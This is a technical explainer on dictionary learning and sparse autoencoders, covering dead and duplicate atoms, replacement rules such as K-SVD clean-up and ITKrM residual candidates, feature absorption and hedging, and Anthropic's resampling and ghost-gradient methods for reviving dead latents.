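A unit that wins less than its equal share, $1/N$, gets a head start, and one that wins more gets a handicap. DeSieno's simulations used 15 units and $C=10$, so a unit that never won had a head start of 0.67. That is large because the inputs lay between 0 and 1, so no squared distance between them could exceed 1.

The inputs clustered near zero, while all the units started at 0.5. With the head start, the units spread out properly within 3,200 inputs, but without it they still had not done so after 32,000. At two other learning rates, several units never won without the head start. The head start also left a lasting bias that made units in crowded regions less sensitive than they should have been.

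Equal use of the entries suits compression, because a codebook of a given size conveys the most information when every entry is equally likely. K-SVD, which aims to find the atoms that generated the data, also favors equal use.

### One K-SVD iteration

After the coding step, K-SVD updates each atom from the error that would remain without it. For atom $j$, that error is

$$E_j=Y-\sum_{l\neq j}d_l\,x^{(l)},$$

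where $x^{(l)}$ is row $l$ of the code matrix $X$, which holds the weights of atom $l$ on all the signals. K-SVD keeps only the columns of $E_j$ for signals that use the atom, and decomposes what is left. The first left singular vector becomes the new atom. The first right singular vector, multiplied by the largest singular value, gives the new weights.

K-SVD has to drop the columns for signals that don't use the atom, because decomposing the whole of $E_j$ would make almost all the new weights nonzero and the codes would no longer be sparse. As a result, no signal can start using an atom during the update. If no signal already uses the atom, the matrix has no columns to decompose, and the atom stays unchanged.

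Other update rules break down at the same place. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding (2009)* describes a method that processes signals one at a time or in small batches. It stores two running sums, $A=\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}$ and $B=\sum_i y_ix_i^{\top}$, and computes

$$u_j=\frac{1}{A_{jj}}\left(B_j-DA_j\right)+d_j,$$

where $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the $j$th columns. If $u_j$ is longer than 1, the method scales it back to length 1, and the result is the new atom. The number $A_{jj}$ is the sum of the atom's squared weights, so for an atom that has never been active the formula divides zero by zero. A small penalty on the size of the dictionary would avoid the division by zero, but it would also shrink the unused atom to nothing.

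An example with three signals shows how an atom can stay unused. It uses the earlier atoms $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the signals $y_1=(1,2)$, $y_2=(2,2)$ and $y_3=(3,1)$, with one atom per signal. The coding step assigns $y_1$ and $y_2$ to $d_3$, and $y_3$ to $d_1$, so $d_2$ is unused. The total squared error is 1.32.

The update turns $d_1$ to point at $y_3$. It turns $d_3$ to $(0.615,\,0.788)$, the best single direction for $y_1$ and $y_2$ together, and the error falls to 0.315. It leaves $d_2$ unchanged. The next coding step assigns every signal the same atom as before, so the algorithm has converged with a third of its dictionary unused.

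The atom $d_2$ is idle for a different reason than many dead latents. The coding step, usually orthogonal matching pursuit, compares every atom with every signal, a search that a sparse autoencoder does not perform. It can select even an atom that points away from the signal, because weights can be negative. Each coding step therefore reconsiders an unused atom, but always selects other atoms instead because they have moved closer to the data.

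### The replacement rules

Aharon and colleagues added two clean-up rules to K-SVD because, like K-means, it can get stuck in poor local optima. If too few signals use an atom, given the number of atoms and signals, the first rule replaces it with the signal that the rest of the dictionary represents worst, scaled to length one. The second rule does the same to one atom of any pair whose absolute inner product exceeds a threshold.

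In the three-signal example, $y_1$ has the largest remaining error, 0.196. Replacing $d_2$ with $y_1$ scaled to unit length, $(0.447,\,0.894)$, gives $y_1$ an atom of its own. The next update can then align $d_3$ with $y_2$, which reduces the total error to zero.

A copy of a badly represented signal is a better replacement for an unused atom than a random direction, because the new atom is likely to be used for at least that signal. In 64 dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/64 of a signal's squared length. However, the worst-represented signal could be an outlier unlike anything else in the data, and then the new atom would soon be under-used too.

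Another common choice is to replace an unused atom with a random training signal. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* reports that this solves most cases in practice, and that unused atoms usually result from a very bad starting dictionary. For harder cases with a strong sparsity penalty, the paper suggests starting with a weaker penalty and gradually raising it. Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, describes redrawing atoms at random as the standard procedure but prefers replacement candidates learned from the residuals.

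Aharon and colleagues did not specify how many uses an atom needs to avoid replacement, and later software uses different thresholds. In *The Adaptive Dictionary Learning Toolbox*, Rusu and Schnass tested a threshold of 50 uses on 10,000 signals, each built from 6 of 192 atoms. That is roughly a sixth of the 312 or so uses an average atom would have. In *added temp versions of rlsdla*, idamnjanovic (2011) added a clean-up function to the SMALLbox toolbox that requires only 4 uses, but that version of the code never calls it.

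### The equal-importance assumption

Replacing atoms that fall below these thresholds assumes that low use is a sign of failure. Aharon and colleagues justified this by noting that signals far outnumber atoms and that their model suggests all atoms are equally important. Under those conditions, they found replacement "very effective in avoiding local minima and over-fitting".

The assumption was true of their synthetic test. They made 1,500 signals, each from 3 of 50 atoms chosen at random, so each true atom went into about 90 signals, give or take 9. If only 20 signals in such data use a learned atom, that atom is almost certainly wrong, and replacing it does no harm.

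Suppose that one true atom occurs in only 3 of the 1,500 signals. Even if the dictionary has learned it perfectly, only about 3 signals will use it, so a rule requiring at least 4 uses would mark it for replacement. The use count cannot distinguish a correct but rarely used atom from one that has learned nothing.

The K-SVD rule measures how well the dictionary represents each signal without the atom it is about to replace, so removing a correct rare atom raises the error on its three signals. If the error rises enough, one of those signals becomes the worst represented and supplies the replacement. The new atom then contains the rare direction, but mixed with the other atoms that make up the signal, because it copies the whole signal. Later updates may remove some of that mixture, but too few signals will still use the atom at the next check.

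Choosing the signal with the largest error as the replacement can recover a rare direction only if that direction is strong. If the direction appears in a signal with strength $a$ and is nearly orthogonal to the other atoms, losing it adds about $a^2$ to that signal's squared error. A weak direction adds little, so an unrelated signal is likely to be chosen instead. The SMALLbox function doesn't favor even strong directions, because it takes the next signal from a list without measuring errors.

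Dictionaries trained on language models use their atoms very unequally. In a dictionary of 1 million atoms with 50 active on each token, the average atom is active on 1 token in 20,000. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens is 500 times rarer than that, so a rule that compares each atom's use with the average would keep discarding the atom that represents it.

Aharon and colleagues knew that the assumption was a simplification. In their face-image dictionary, they made an exception for the constant atom, which every patch used. Their list of future work included weights that would let some atoms be used more often than others.

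### How much replacement improves reconstruction

*The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning* (Irofti, 2016) compared several of these strategies. Irofti trained dictionaries on 2,048 random image patches of 8 by 8 pixels, with 8 atoms per patch, for 50 iterations, and averaged the results over 10 runs. He either kept each unused atom, replaced it with a random direction, or replaced it with the worst-represented patch. He tested patch replacement both as the update reached each unused atom and for all unused atoms together after the update.

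The table shows the root mean square error per pixel for K-SVD and NSGK, a related method whose update also accounts for how the dictionary and codes have changed since the previous iteration.

| Method and number of atoms | No replacement | Random direction | Worst patch, during the update | Worst patches, after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD, 128 | 0.0294 | 0.0267 | 0.0191 | 0.0194 |
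| K-SVD, 256 | 0.0291 | 0.0240 | 0.0168 | 0.0167 |
| K-SVD, 512 | 0.0257 | 0.0177 | 0.0123 | 0.0110 |
| NSGK, 128 | 0.0250 | 0.0247 | 0.0206 | 0.0198 |
| NSGK, 256 | 0.0221 | 0.0226 | 0.0209 | 0.0176 |
| NSGK, 512 | 0.0168 | 0.0168 | 0.0180 | 0.0121 |

For K-SVD with 512 atoms, replacing unused atoms with random directions lowered the error by 31%, and replacing them in bulk with the worst patches lowered it by 57%. Extra atoms were mostly wasted without replacement. Going from 128 to 512 atoms reduced the error by only 13%, compared with 43% under bulk replacement. A dictionary of 128 atoms with worst-patch replacement had a lower error than one of 512 atoms without it. Two other variants of K-SVD gave nearly the same results.

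NSGK was the exception. Random directions made it slightly worse at 256 atoms and no better at 512, and replacing atoms during the update raised its error by 7% at 512 atoms. Bulk replacement still helped at every size. Irofti does not explain the difference. NSGK relies on a comparison with the previous dictionary, and swapping an atom halfway through an update may disrupt that comparison.

Irofti also observed that once an atom fell out of use, no signal ever used it again. The coding step could in principle select it again, but the other atoms keep adapting to the data while the unused one stays the same. He concluded that deleting such atoms would save storage and computation without affecting the approximation.

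In the slides for his talk, Irofti went beyond deleting unused atoms and added a penalty to push atoms out of use. The penalty term in the loss is $\mu\sum_j\lVert x^{(j)}\rVert_2$, where $x^{(j)}$ holds all the weights of atom $j$, and the algorithm deletes any atom whose weights all reach zero. He tested this on 2,000 signals of 50 dimensions whose underlying structure had 4 dimensions. Starting from 100 atoms, the method cut the dictionary to 4 in fewer than 10 iterations, with an error close to that of a direct singular value decomposition.

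Deletion also removes rare atoms more readily than common ones. If an atom is orthogonal to the others and $r$ signals contain it at strength $a$, its weights stay above zero only when $a\sqrt r$ exceeds $\mu$, assuming the loss uses half the squared error, as Irofti's does. An atom in 4 signals must therefore be ten times as strong as one in 400 signals to be kept.

Irofti measured reconstruction error on the same patches that supplied the new atoms, so some of the 57% improvement may come from memorising patches. With 512 atoms and 2,048 patches, a dictionary could store a quarter of the patches. Storing a random quarter would lower the error by about 13%, and storing the worst-reconstructed quarter would lower it by more.

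The experiment also cannot show whether replacement found the true atoms, because nobody knows the true atoms for natural images. Testing this requires synthetic data, where the true atoms are known. On such data, Rusu and Schnass count a true atom as recovered if its inner product with a learned atom exceeds 0.99.

A dictionary can reach zero error without containing any of the true atoms, as the three-signal example shows. Suppose the signals came from the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that $y_1$ is the first plus twice the second, and so on. The starting dictionary contained both true atoms. After replacement, the error was zero but neither true atom was left, because the algorithm could use only one atom per signal and had learned a copy of each signal.

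## Duplicate and merged atoms

A learned dictionary can lack some of the true atoms even when all its atoms are used regularly. This happens when two learned atoms converge to the same true atom, which leaves another learned atom to represent two true atoms at once. A rule that looks for under-used atoms does not detect this problem.

Schnass analysed this failure in *Dictionary learning* with an algorithm named ITKrM, short for iterative thresholding and K residual means. For each signal, the coding step selects the $k$ atoms with the largest absolute inner products, all at once, and computes the residual $r$ that remains after the best fit with those atoms. The update then replaces each atom $d_j$ with

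$$\sum_{i\,:\,j\text{ selected}}\big[\,r_i+(d_j\cdot y_i)\,d_j\,\big]\,\operatorname{sign}(d_j\cdot y_i),$$

scaled to length one. Each signal that uses the atom contributes the part that the atom already explains, plus the part that no selected atom explains.

In a small test, Schnass used 48 true atoms in 32 dimensions, chosen so that no two had an inner product above 0.18. Each signal combined two atoms with nearly equal weights, plus noise. The algorithm ran from ten random starts, with 20,000 new signals in each of 25 iterations. It found 46 of the 48 atoms in four runs and 44 in the other six.

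The number of missing atoms was always even. When two were missing, the learned dictionary contained one true atom twice and an equal mixture of the two missing atoms. When four were missing, it contained two duplicates and two mixtures.

### Why training stays there

To see why the algorithm does not escape, suppose that the 48 true atoms $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_{48}$ are orthogonal. (In 32 dimensions they can only be roughly so.) The learned dictionary has

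$$d_1=d_2=\phi_1,\qquad d_3=\frac{\phi_2+\phi_3}{\sqrt2},$$

and every other learned atom is correct. Each signal combines two true atoms with random signs and weights close to 1, with small differences that break ties. There are 1,128 possible pairs of atoms, and the coding step treats them as follows, where $\phi_j$ stands for any of the 45 correctly learned atoms.

| True atoms in the signal | Share of signals | Learned atoms selected | Residual |
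|---|---|---|---|
| Two correctly learned atoms | 87.8% | The right two | 0 |
| $\phi_1$ and $\phi_j$ | 4.0% | Both copies of $\phi_1$ half the time, otherwise one copy and $d_j$ | $\pm\phi_j$ or 0 |
| $\phi_2$ or $\phi_3$, with $\phi_j$ | 8.0% | $d_3$ and $d_j$ | $\pm\tfrac12(\phi_2-\phi_3)$ |
| $\phi_1$, with $\phi_2$ or $\phi_3$ | 0.2% | Both copies of $\phi_1$ | $\pm\phi_2$ or $\pm\phi_3$ |
| $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$, same sign | 0.04% | $d_3$ and an arbitrary atom | About 0 |
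| $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$, opposite signs | 0.04% | Two nearly arbitrary atoms | About $\pm(\phi_2-\phi_3)$ |

When a signal contains $\phi_3$ and a correctly learned atom, the merged atom $d_3$ explains $\tfrac12(\phi_2+\phi_3)$ of it and leaves a residual of $\tfrac12(\phi_3-\phi_2)$. These add up to $\phi_3$, so the signal pulls $d_3$ towards $\phi_3$. Signals that contain $\phi_2$ are just as common and pull $d_3$ equally hard towards $\phi_2$, so the average is again an equal mixture of $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$.

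The two copies of $\phi_1$ stay where they are for a different reason. Signals that use both copies often leave a residual of $\phi_j$, but its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so these contributions cancel over many signals. Only signals that contain $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ with opposite signs could pull a copy towards the missing direction, and they make up one signal in 2,256.

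The problem is hard to detect from selection frequencies or reconstruction error. In this example, the algorithm selects each copy about three-quarters as often as a correct atom, and the merged atom about twice as often. The missing atoms add an error of about 3% of the signals' squared length, compared with about 6% from the noise in Schnass's test.

The 2018 paper only sketches a proof that such states are stable. A later version of *Dictionary learning*, by Marie Christine Pali and Schnass, says more cautiously that the states seem to exist and that a full proof is in preparation. The failure is most likely when signals are very sparse and have little noise.

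### Learning a replacement from the residuals

K-SVD's rule for similar atoms would detect the duplicate, because the two copies have an inner product of 1. But removing one copy helps only if its replacement learns the missing direction.

A random replacement atom rarely gets a chance to learn. In 32 dimensions, its inner product with any given true atom is typically about 0.18. On a signal that contains $\phi_3$ and a correctly learned atom, existing atoms have inner products of 0.71 and 1 with those components, so the coding step selects them instead. The random atom has a real chance of being selected only on the rare signals that contain $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ with opposite signs, and even then another atom may fit slightly better.

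If the coding step selects the random atom for such a signal, the update moves that atom close to $\phi_2-\phi_3$. The atom then matches signals containing $\phi_2$ or $\phi_3$ as well as the merged atom does. Any small imbalance grows with each iteration until one atom has rotated to $\phi_2$ and the other to $\phi_3$. With noisy signals, or while other atoms are still inaccurate, the random atom can take a very long time to get close to $\phi_2-\phi_3$.

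The residuals offer a shortcut. In the table, 90 of the 1,128 pairs leave a residual along $\phi_2-\phi_3$, whereas any particular correct atom $\phi_j$ appears as a residual for only one pair, and only half the time. Schnass therefore runs a small dictionary-learning problem on the residuals alone:

1. Start with a few random candidate atoms.
2. Assign each residual to the candidate with the largest absolute inner product.
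3. Replace each candidate with the sum of its residuals, after flipping signs so that they point the same way, and rescale it to length one.
4. Repeat a few times on fresh batches of signals.

When two dictionary atoms become too similar, the algorithm deletes the less used one or merges them, then fills the empty slot with a candidate atom. It rejects candidates that resemble an existing atom and prefers those that explain a substantial part of many residuals. For 192 atoms in 128 dimensions, a candidate explains a substantial part of a residual if their inner product is at least 0.31 times the residual's length. If the residuals were pure noise, a given candidate would reach this threshold for at most about one in 192 of them.

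Pali and Schnass prefer this to copying the largest residual, which is often an outlier or noise. If several pairs of atoms have merged, taking the main principal component of the residuals instead is likely to blend their differences, which makes the component a weaker competitor for each merged atom.

### How much the candidates help

The main test used 192 random atoms in 128 dimensions and signals built from 6 atoms each. Schnass replaced 5% of the signals with pure noise, supplied 120,000 fresh signals per iteration, and averaged the results over 20 starts.

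| Replacement of similar atoms | True atoms missing |
|---|---|
| None | About 1% after 100 iterations |
| Random directions | About 0.1% after 100 iterations |
| Candidates learned from residuals | None after at most 55 iterations |

One percent of 192 is about two atoms per run, or one duplicate and one merged atom. The algorithm could also replace unused atoms, but it never did, even in the runs that missed part of the dictionary.

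Schnass tried three similarity thresholds, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the results with candidates held for all of them. The lowest threshold triggered about 16 replacements per run and the highest fewer than one. With candidates, recovery was faster when more atoms were replaced. Random replacement worked slightly better at the higher thresholds, because a low threshold sometimes discards an atom that is still converging to a missing true atom.

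Rusu and Schnass built the same idea into their toolbox for other algorithms, including K-SVD. In their tests on synthetic signals, all four combinations of coding step and update rule recovered the correct dictionary and its size when they could also add and remove atoms. Results were worse on real images, where Pali and Schnass report that K-SVD with orthogonal matching pursuit tended to draw new atoms into the few directions where the signals are strongest, producing many similar atoms and little improvement in reconstruction. Language-model activations that vary mainly in a few directions may cause the same problem.

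### When an iteration makes progress

Schnass also proved that one iteration of ITKrM brings the learned dictionary closer to the true one, as measured by the largest gap $\lVert\phi_j-d_j\rVert$ between a true atom and its learned counterpart. The result requires that the true atoms are dissimilar enough for the sparsity level, that there are enough signals, and that the learned atoms are not too similar to one another or crowded around a few directions.

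If the learned dictionary is already fairly close to the true one, those conditions suffice. If it is farther away, each learned atom must also match its own true atom much better than any other. In the version by Pali and Schnass, with $m$ atoms and up to a constant factor, this means

$$\min_j|\phi_j\cdot d_j|\ \ge\ \log m\cdot\max_{i\neq j}|\phi_i\cdot d_j| .$$

Then the distance shrinks by a fixed factor. A duplicate violates this condition because one of the copies has to be matched to a missing atom. Its inner product with that atom is 0, while its inner product with another true atom is 1. The theorem covers a single iteration and does not show that the updated dictionary will meet the conditions again, so it does not guarantee convergence.

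Nobody can check the matching condition during training because it depends on the true atoms, which are unknown. The similarity between learned atoms is easy to measure, but it can reveal duplication late. For example, two learned atoms at 45 degrees to the same true atom, on opposite sides of it, are orthogonal to each other. Schnass constructed a starting dictionary with a coherence of only 0.52, and the algorithm still missed 16 atoms when it started from there.

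### Choosing the size and the sparsity level

A wrong dictionary size also produces mixtures. If the dictionary has one atom too few, Schnass expects, at best, that one atom merges two true ones and the rest are correct. If it has one too many, the most useful extra atom is a mixture of two true atoms that often occur together, because one atom can then represent both. This mixture replaces the two true atoms on signals that contain both, and makes the estimates of those atoms less accurate.

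The adaptive version of ITKrM therefore adjusts the dictionary size and the sparsity level. It starts with $k=1$ and raises or lowers $k$ by one according to how many atoms stand out from the noise in an average signal. It merges similar atoms, adds promising candidates, and deletes atoms that too rarely have a weight clearly larger than noise would produce. New atoms are exempt from deletion for several iterations.

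On signals built from 4, 6 or 8 atoms, this version recovered all 192 true atoms whether it started with 128, 192 or 512. Signals with 8, 10 or 12 atoms were harder, and recovery depended heavily on the minimum number of reliable uses. The algorithm never recovered the full dictionary with a minimum of 128 uses among 120,000 signals, but it did with a higher minimum. With the minimum at 128 and a start of 512 atoms, it kept about 1.5 times too many and recovered only about half of the true ones, although most of the others were near misses.

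The drawback of a higher minimum is that it can delete rare atoms. On patches from one photograph, doubling the minimum from about 266 to 532 uses cut the dictionary from about 106 atoms to 54. The deleted atoms were the least used, and removing them barely changed the reconstruction error.

### Near-duplicate latents

An exact duplicate would also persist in a sparse autoencoder. Two latents with the same encoder row, offset and atom receive the same gradients, so gradient descent cannot separate them. The code becomes ambiguous, because any split of the weight between the copies gives the same reconstruction. An L1 penalty does not discourage this, since two weights of 1 incur the same penalty as one weight of 2. But with TopK, the copies take up two of the $k$ places, and a JumpReLU penalty counts them as two active latents.

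It is less clear how often training produces near-duplicates. Schnass's stability argument does not carry over directly, because it needs random signs to cancel the residuals, and the weights a sparse autoencoder puts on its atoms are never negative. The rare latents in Nanda's replication were duplicates only in their encoder directions, since their atoms differed.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe two latents that could be mistaken for duplicates. They compared latents from Gemma Scope, a collection of open autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. Both latents had encoder rows aligned with the probe for words starting with L, but one fired on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L".

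This is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept among several latents. The two latents respond to different tokens, and a classifier detects the letter much better using both than using only one. The parallel with Schnass's duplicates is therefore weak, and merging latents because they point in the same direction could erase a real distinction.

### Feature absorption

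The main finding of *A is for Absorption* concerns features that form a hierarchy, in which a specific feature occurs only when a more general one does. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. The natural dictionary has a separate latent for each of these two features, and both latents fire on "short". Training can make the code sparser by adding the "starts with S" direction to the atom for "short" and keeping the general latent silent on that word.

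If a signal is the sum of two orthogonal features of length one, $f_0$ (general) and $f_1$ (specific), separate atoms represent it with two weights of 1, giving an L1 norm of 2. The single atom $(f_0+f_1)/\sqrt2$ represents it with one weight of about 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the signal perfectly, so an L1 penalty favours the absorbed version.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four orthogonal features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned each one correctly. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the specific feature's atom became the sum of the two, and the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

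In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching the "short" latent off reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. With the probe direction removed from its atom, switching the latent off had no significant effect.

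Chanin and colleagues tested several hundred language-model autoencoders and found absorption in all of them, with more in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent dominates. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) also covers partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

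Absorption is most like the surplus atom that Schnass describes, which combines two atoms that often occur together. It also resembles a merged atom, since one atom is the sum of two true ones. In the duplicate-and-merge state, however, the true dictionary would give a lower error, and the residuals indicate what is missing. Absorption gives a lower loss than the true dictionary, and its residual can be zero, which leaves nothing for a candidate learned from residuals to correct.

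A similarity threshold would not reliably help either. In the four-feature example, a threshold of 0.7 would flag the absorbed atom, whose inner product with the general one is 0.71, but it would not flag the "short" latent, whose similarity to the probe direction is 0.12.

### Feature hedging

Latents also mix features when the dictionary has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a latent for one feature picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

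They illustrate this with a single latent and two orthogonal features. Suppose $f_1$ occurs alone in 30% of signals, $f_1$ and $f_2$ occur together in 10%, and the rest are empty. A latent that represents only $f_1$ misses $f_2$ in a tenth of the signals, for an average squared error of 0.1. The best single direction is proportional to $f_1+0.30f_2$, which lowers the error to 0.07. Minimizing the error therefore makes the latent respond to a mixture, even though it could have represented $f_1$ exactly.

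If the features are less likely to occur together than apart, the latent includes a negative component of the missing feature. A strong L1 penalty can prevent mixing when the features are positively correlated but each also occurs alone. It does not help when one feature always implies the other, or when the correlation is negative.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If an old atom had absorbed a component of a feature that lacked its own latent, it should lose that component once a new latent represents the feature. On Gemma 2 2B, the old atoms shifted more along the new atoms than along random directions at every dictionary size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. The effect was much stronger in small dictionaries.

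In one case, a single added latent came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction had represented "rel", an HTML attribute that pages often use to link to stylesheets.

Hedging is the closest counterpart of merged atoms, particularly of Schnass's dictionary with one atom too few. The proportions differ because the correlation determines how much of each feature goes into the mixture. But the residuals still contain the missing information. In the two-feature example they all lie along $f_2-0.30f_1$, just as residuals in the classical case lie along the difference of the merged atoms. Learning new atoms from residuals could therefore help with hedging in a way it cannot with absorption.

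Dead latents probably make hedging worse, since they reduce the number of latents that can represent features, but enlarging the dictionary increases absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, which require nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the input on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging in their small inner subsets. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner subsets less weight in the loss, which improved several benchmark scores but did not remove either problem.

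### A wrong sparsity level

Schnass had already pointed out that a wrong $k$ can make false dictionaries stable. Suppose every signal uses exactly $k$ true atoms, but the algorithm may use $k+1$. It can then replace two true atoms with two different mixtures of them, because combining both mixtures reproduces either original. If the algorithm may use only $k-1$ atoms, it has to omit one from every signal, so with orthogonal atoms and equal weights, a dictionary missing one atom does no worse than the complete one.

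In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that when features are correlated, setting an autoencoder's $k$ too low favours false dictionaries over the true one. They trained an autoencoder with $k=5$ on 50 orthogonal features, of which 11 were active on average. Its latents were mixtures of features, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same $k$. They also prove that when $k$ is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error.

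Setting $k$ slightly too low was enough to make latents mix features. With five features and an average of two active, they started training from the correct solution but set $k$ to 1.8, using a method that fixes only the average number of active latents. Four of the latents came to include part of the fifth feature, with a sign that matched the sign of its correlation with the latent's own feature. When $k$ was too high, some latents also became mixtures, but many stayed correct.

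This failure resembles hedging, except that the shortage is of active latents rather than of latents overall. Because of it, comparing autoencoders by reconstruction error at a low $k$ can favour the wrong dictionary. Wang and colleagues found that a lower $k$ also leaves more latents dead.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the absolute cosine similarity between atoms, averaged over all pairs, as a diagnostic for $k$. Atoms that mix some of the same features point in similar directions, so the average should rise when $k$ is wrong. In the 50-feature test, the average was lowest at the true $k$. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once $k$ fell below about 200, and classifiers built on a few latents performed best near that point. Many open autoencoders use fewer than 100 active latents. The average was sometimes nearly flat over a wide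 range of $k$, so the diagnostic is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one.

The average pairwise similarity also cannot replace a check for duplicates. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so a thousand exact duplicates would raise the average by only about two millionths. Coherence, the largest pairwise similarity, would reveal even one duplicate.

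The classical and recent results conflict on whether $k$ should start low or high. Schnass's adaptive algorithm starts at $k=1$ and increases it. ITKrM with candidate replacement still found every atom with $k$ fixed at 4, on signals with 4, 6 or 8 atoms, though less precisely than at $k=6$. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised $k$ from 2 to the correct 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the correct features.

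Much of the difference probably comes from the signals. In Schnass's data, atoms occur together at random and with random signs, so the influence of omitted atoms tends to cancel, whereas the influence of correlated features adds up in the same direction. For language models, this favours starting with many active latents and reducing the number, but Wang and colleagues' active subspace initialisation failed under that schedule.

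## How sparse autoencoders revive dead latents

A new atom in a classical dictionary can be used for any signal at the next coding step, but a new decoder vector in a sparse autoencoder has no effect until the latent's encoder row also responds to some input. The first revival method for language-model autoencoders therefore overwrote both the decoder vector and the encoder row. Most later methods instead leave the weights in place and add a loss term that gives dead latents a gradient.

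### Resampling

Anthropic introduced neuron resampling in 2023, for its dictionaries of a one-layer transformer. Training took 1 million steps, with 8,192 activation vectors in each, and the procedure ran at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000:

1. Mark as dead every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
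3. For each dead latent, draw one of those inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale that input to length one and make it the latent's new atom.
5. Point the encoder row in the same direction, give it a fifth of the average length of the alive latents' rows, and set the latent's offset to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running averages for every weight that changed.

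The four rounds need the loss on about 3.3 million inputs, against more than 8 billion for training, so resampling costs almost nothing.

K-SVD's replacement rule also copies a badly represented signal, but always the worst one. In the earlier three-signal example, the squared errors were 0.196 for $y_1$, 0.119 for $y_2$ and zero for $y_3$, so K-SVD copies $y_1$. If resampling used those errors as its losses, it would copy $y_1$ about 73% of the time and $y_2$ about 27%. A random draw makes sense when thousands of latents need new weights at once, because the few thousand worst inputs may be mostly outliers or near-copies of one another.

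The short encoder row keeps a new latent from disturbing the others. Suppose the seed is an input $y$, measured from the offset $b$, and the existing latents leave a residual $r$ at right angles to their reconstruction, as a least-squares fit would. A new latent that fires at strength $c\lVert y\rVert$ adds $cy$ to the reconstruction, and the squared error becomes

$$\lVert r-cy\rVert^2=(1-2c)\lVert r\rVert^2+c^2\lVert y\rVert^2 .$$

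This is an improvement only if $\lVert r\rVert^2/\lVert y\rVert^2$ exceeds $c/2$. With an encoder row of length one, $c=1$, and the new latent helps on its own seed only if the dictionary was missing more than half of the seed's squared length. With $c=0.2$, the dictionary only needs to have been missing more than a tenth. If similar inputs already have good reconstructions, the new latent adds error to them until training corrects it. That may be why the loss still jumped after resampling. Resampling too often made training diverge.

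Compared with leaving dead latents alone or giving them fresh random weights, resampling lowered the loss and increased the number of latents in the density group that fired more often, which people could usually interpret. Resampling also works on a larger model, GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU autoencoders for that model four times during training, and these generally ended with no more dead latents than their TopK autoencoders.

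Most latents in the ultralow density cluster fire at least once in the window of 102 million vectors, so the procedure does not count them as dead, even if they represent nothing. Longer training killed more of these latents, but the last resampling came a tenth of the way through the run, so any latents that died afterwards stayed dead.

A variant seeds the latent with the residual instead of the input. If the atom and the encoder row are both unit vectors along $r$, the latent fires on its seed at strength $r\cdot y/\lVert r\rVert=\lVert r\rVert$, which is the weight that cancels the error. The new atom also leaves out what the existing latents already reconstruct, which makes up most of a copied input. However, a single residual mixes everything the dictionary missed on one token, including noise, which is why Schnass's candidates average over many residuals. Anthropic compared its method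 only with random weights and with no resampling, so its tests do not show which kind of seed is better.

### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic reported that very large autoencoders could easily have more than half their latents dead even with resampling, and proposed ghost gradients as a replacement. The method runs the autoencoder a second time using only the dead latents, defined as those that have not fired for 2 million samples, and trains them to reproduce the residual.

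In that second pass an exponential replaces the ReLU, because the exponential has a positive slope everywhere. With the sum running over dead latents, the extra loss is

$$v=\sum_{i\ \text{dead}}e^{p_i}d_i,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{ghost}}=\rho\,\lVert r-\gamma v\rVert^2,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{2\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The factor $\gamma$ makes the dead latents' output half as long as the residual, and $\rho$ makes the extra loss equal in size to the ordinary reconstruction error. Training treats both as constants when it computes gradients. The gradient for a dead latent's pre-activation is then

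$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial p_i}=-2\rho\gamma\,e^{p_i}\,d_i\cdot(r-\gamma v).$$

However negative $p_i$ is, it never blocks this push, but a latent at $p_i = -10$ gets less than 1% of the push that an equally well-placed latent at $p_i = -5$ gets.

Anthropic reasoned that an output shorter than its target should usually grow, and that it can grow only if the pre-activations rise. This holds only once the output points roughly towards the target. The gradients over all dead latents sum to $-\rho\lVert r\rVert^2(\cos\theta-\tfrac12)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $r$. On balance, training therefore raises the pre-activations when that angle is below 60 degrees and lowers them when it is above. Random atoms start at nearly right angles to the residual, so they have to turn towards it before most of the latents can be revived.

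Ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none. At equal numbers of alive latents, autoencoders trained with them did at least as well as resampled ones. The method roughly doubled the computation, but Anthropic argued that it could still save computation overall, since a smaller autoencoder with ghost gradients could have as many alive latents as a much larger one with resampling.

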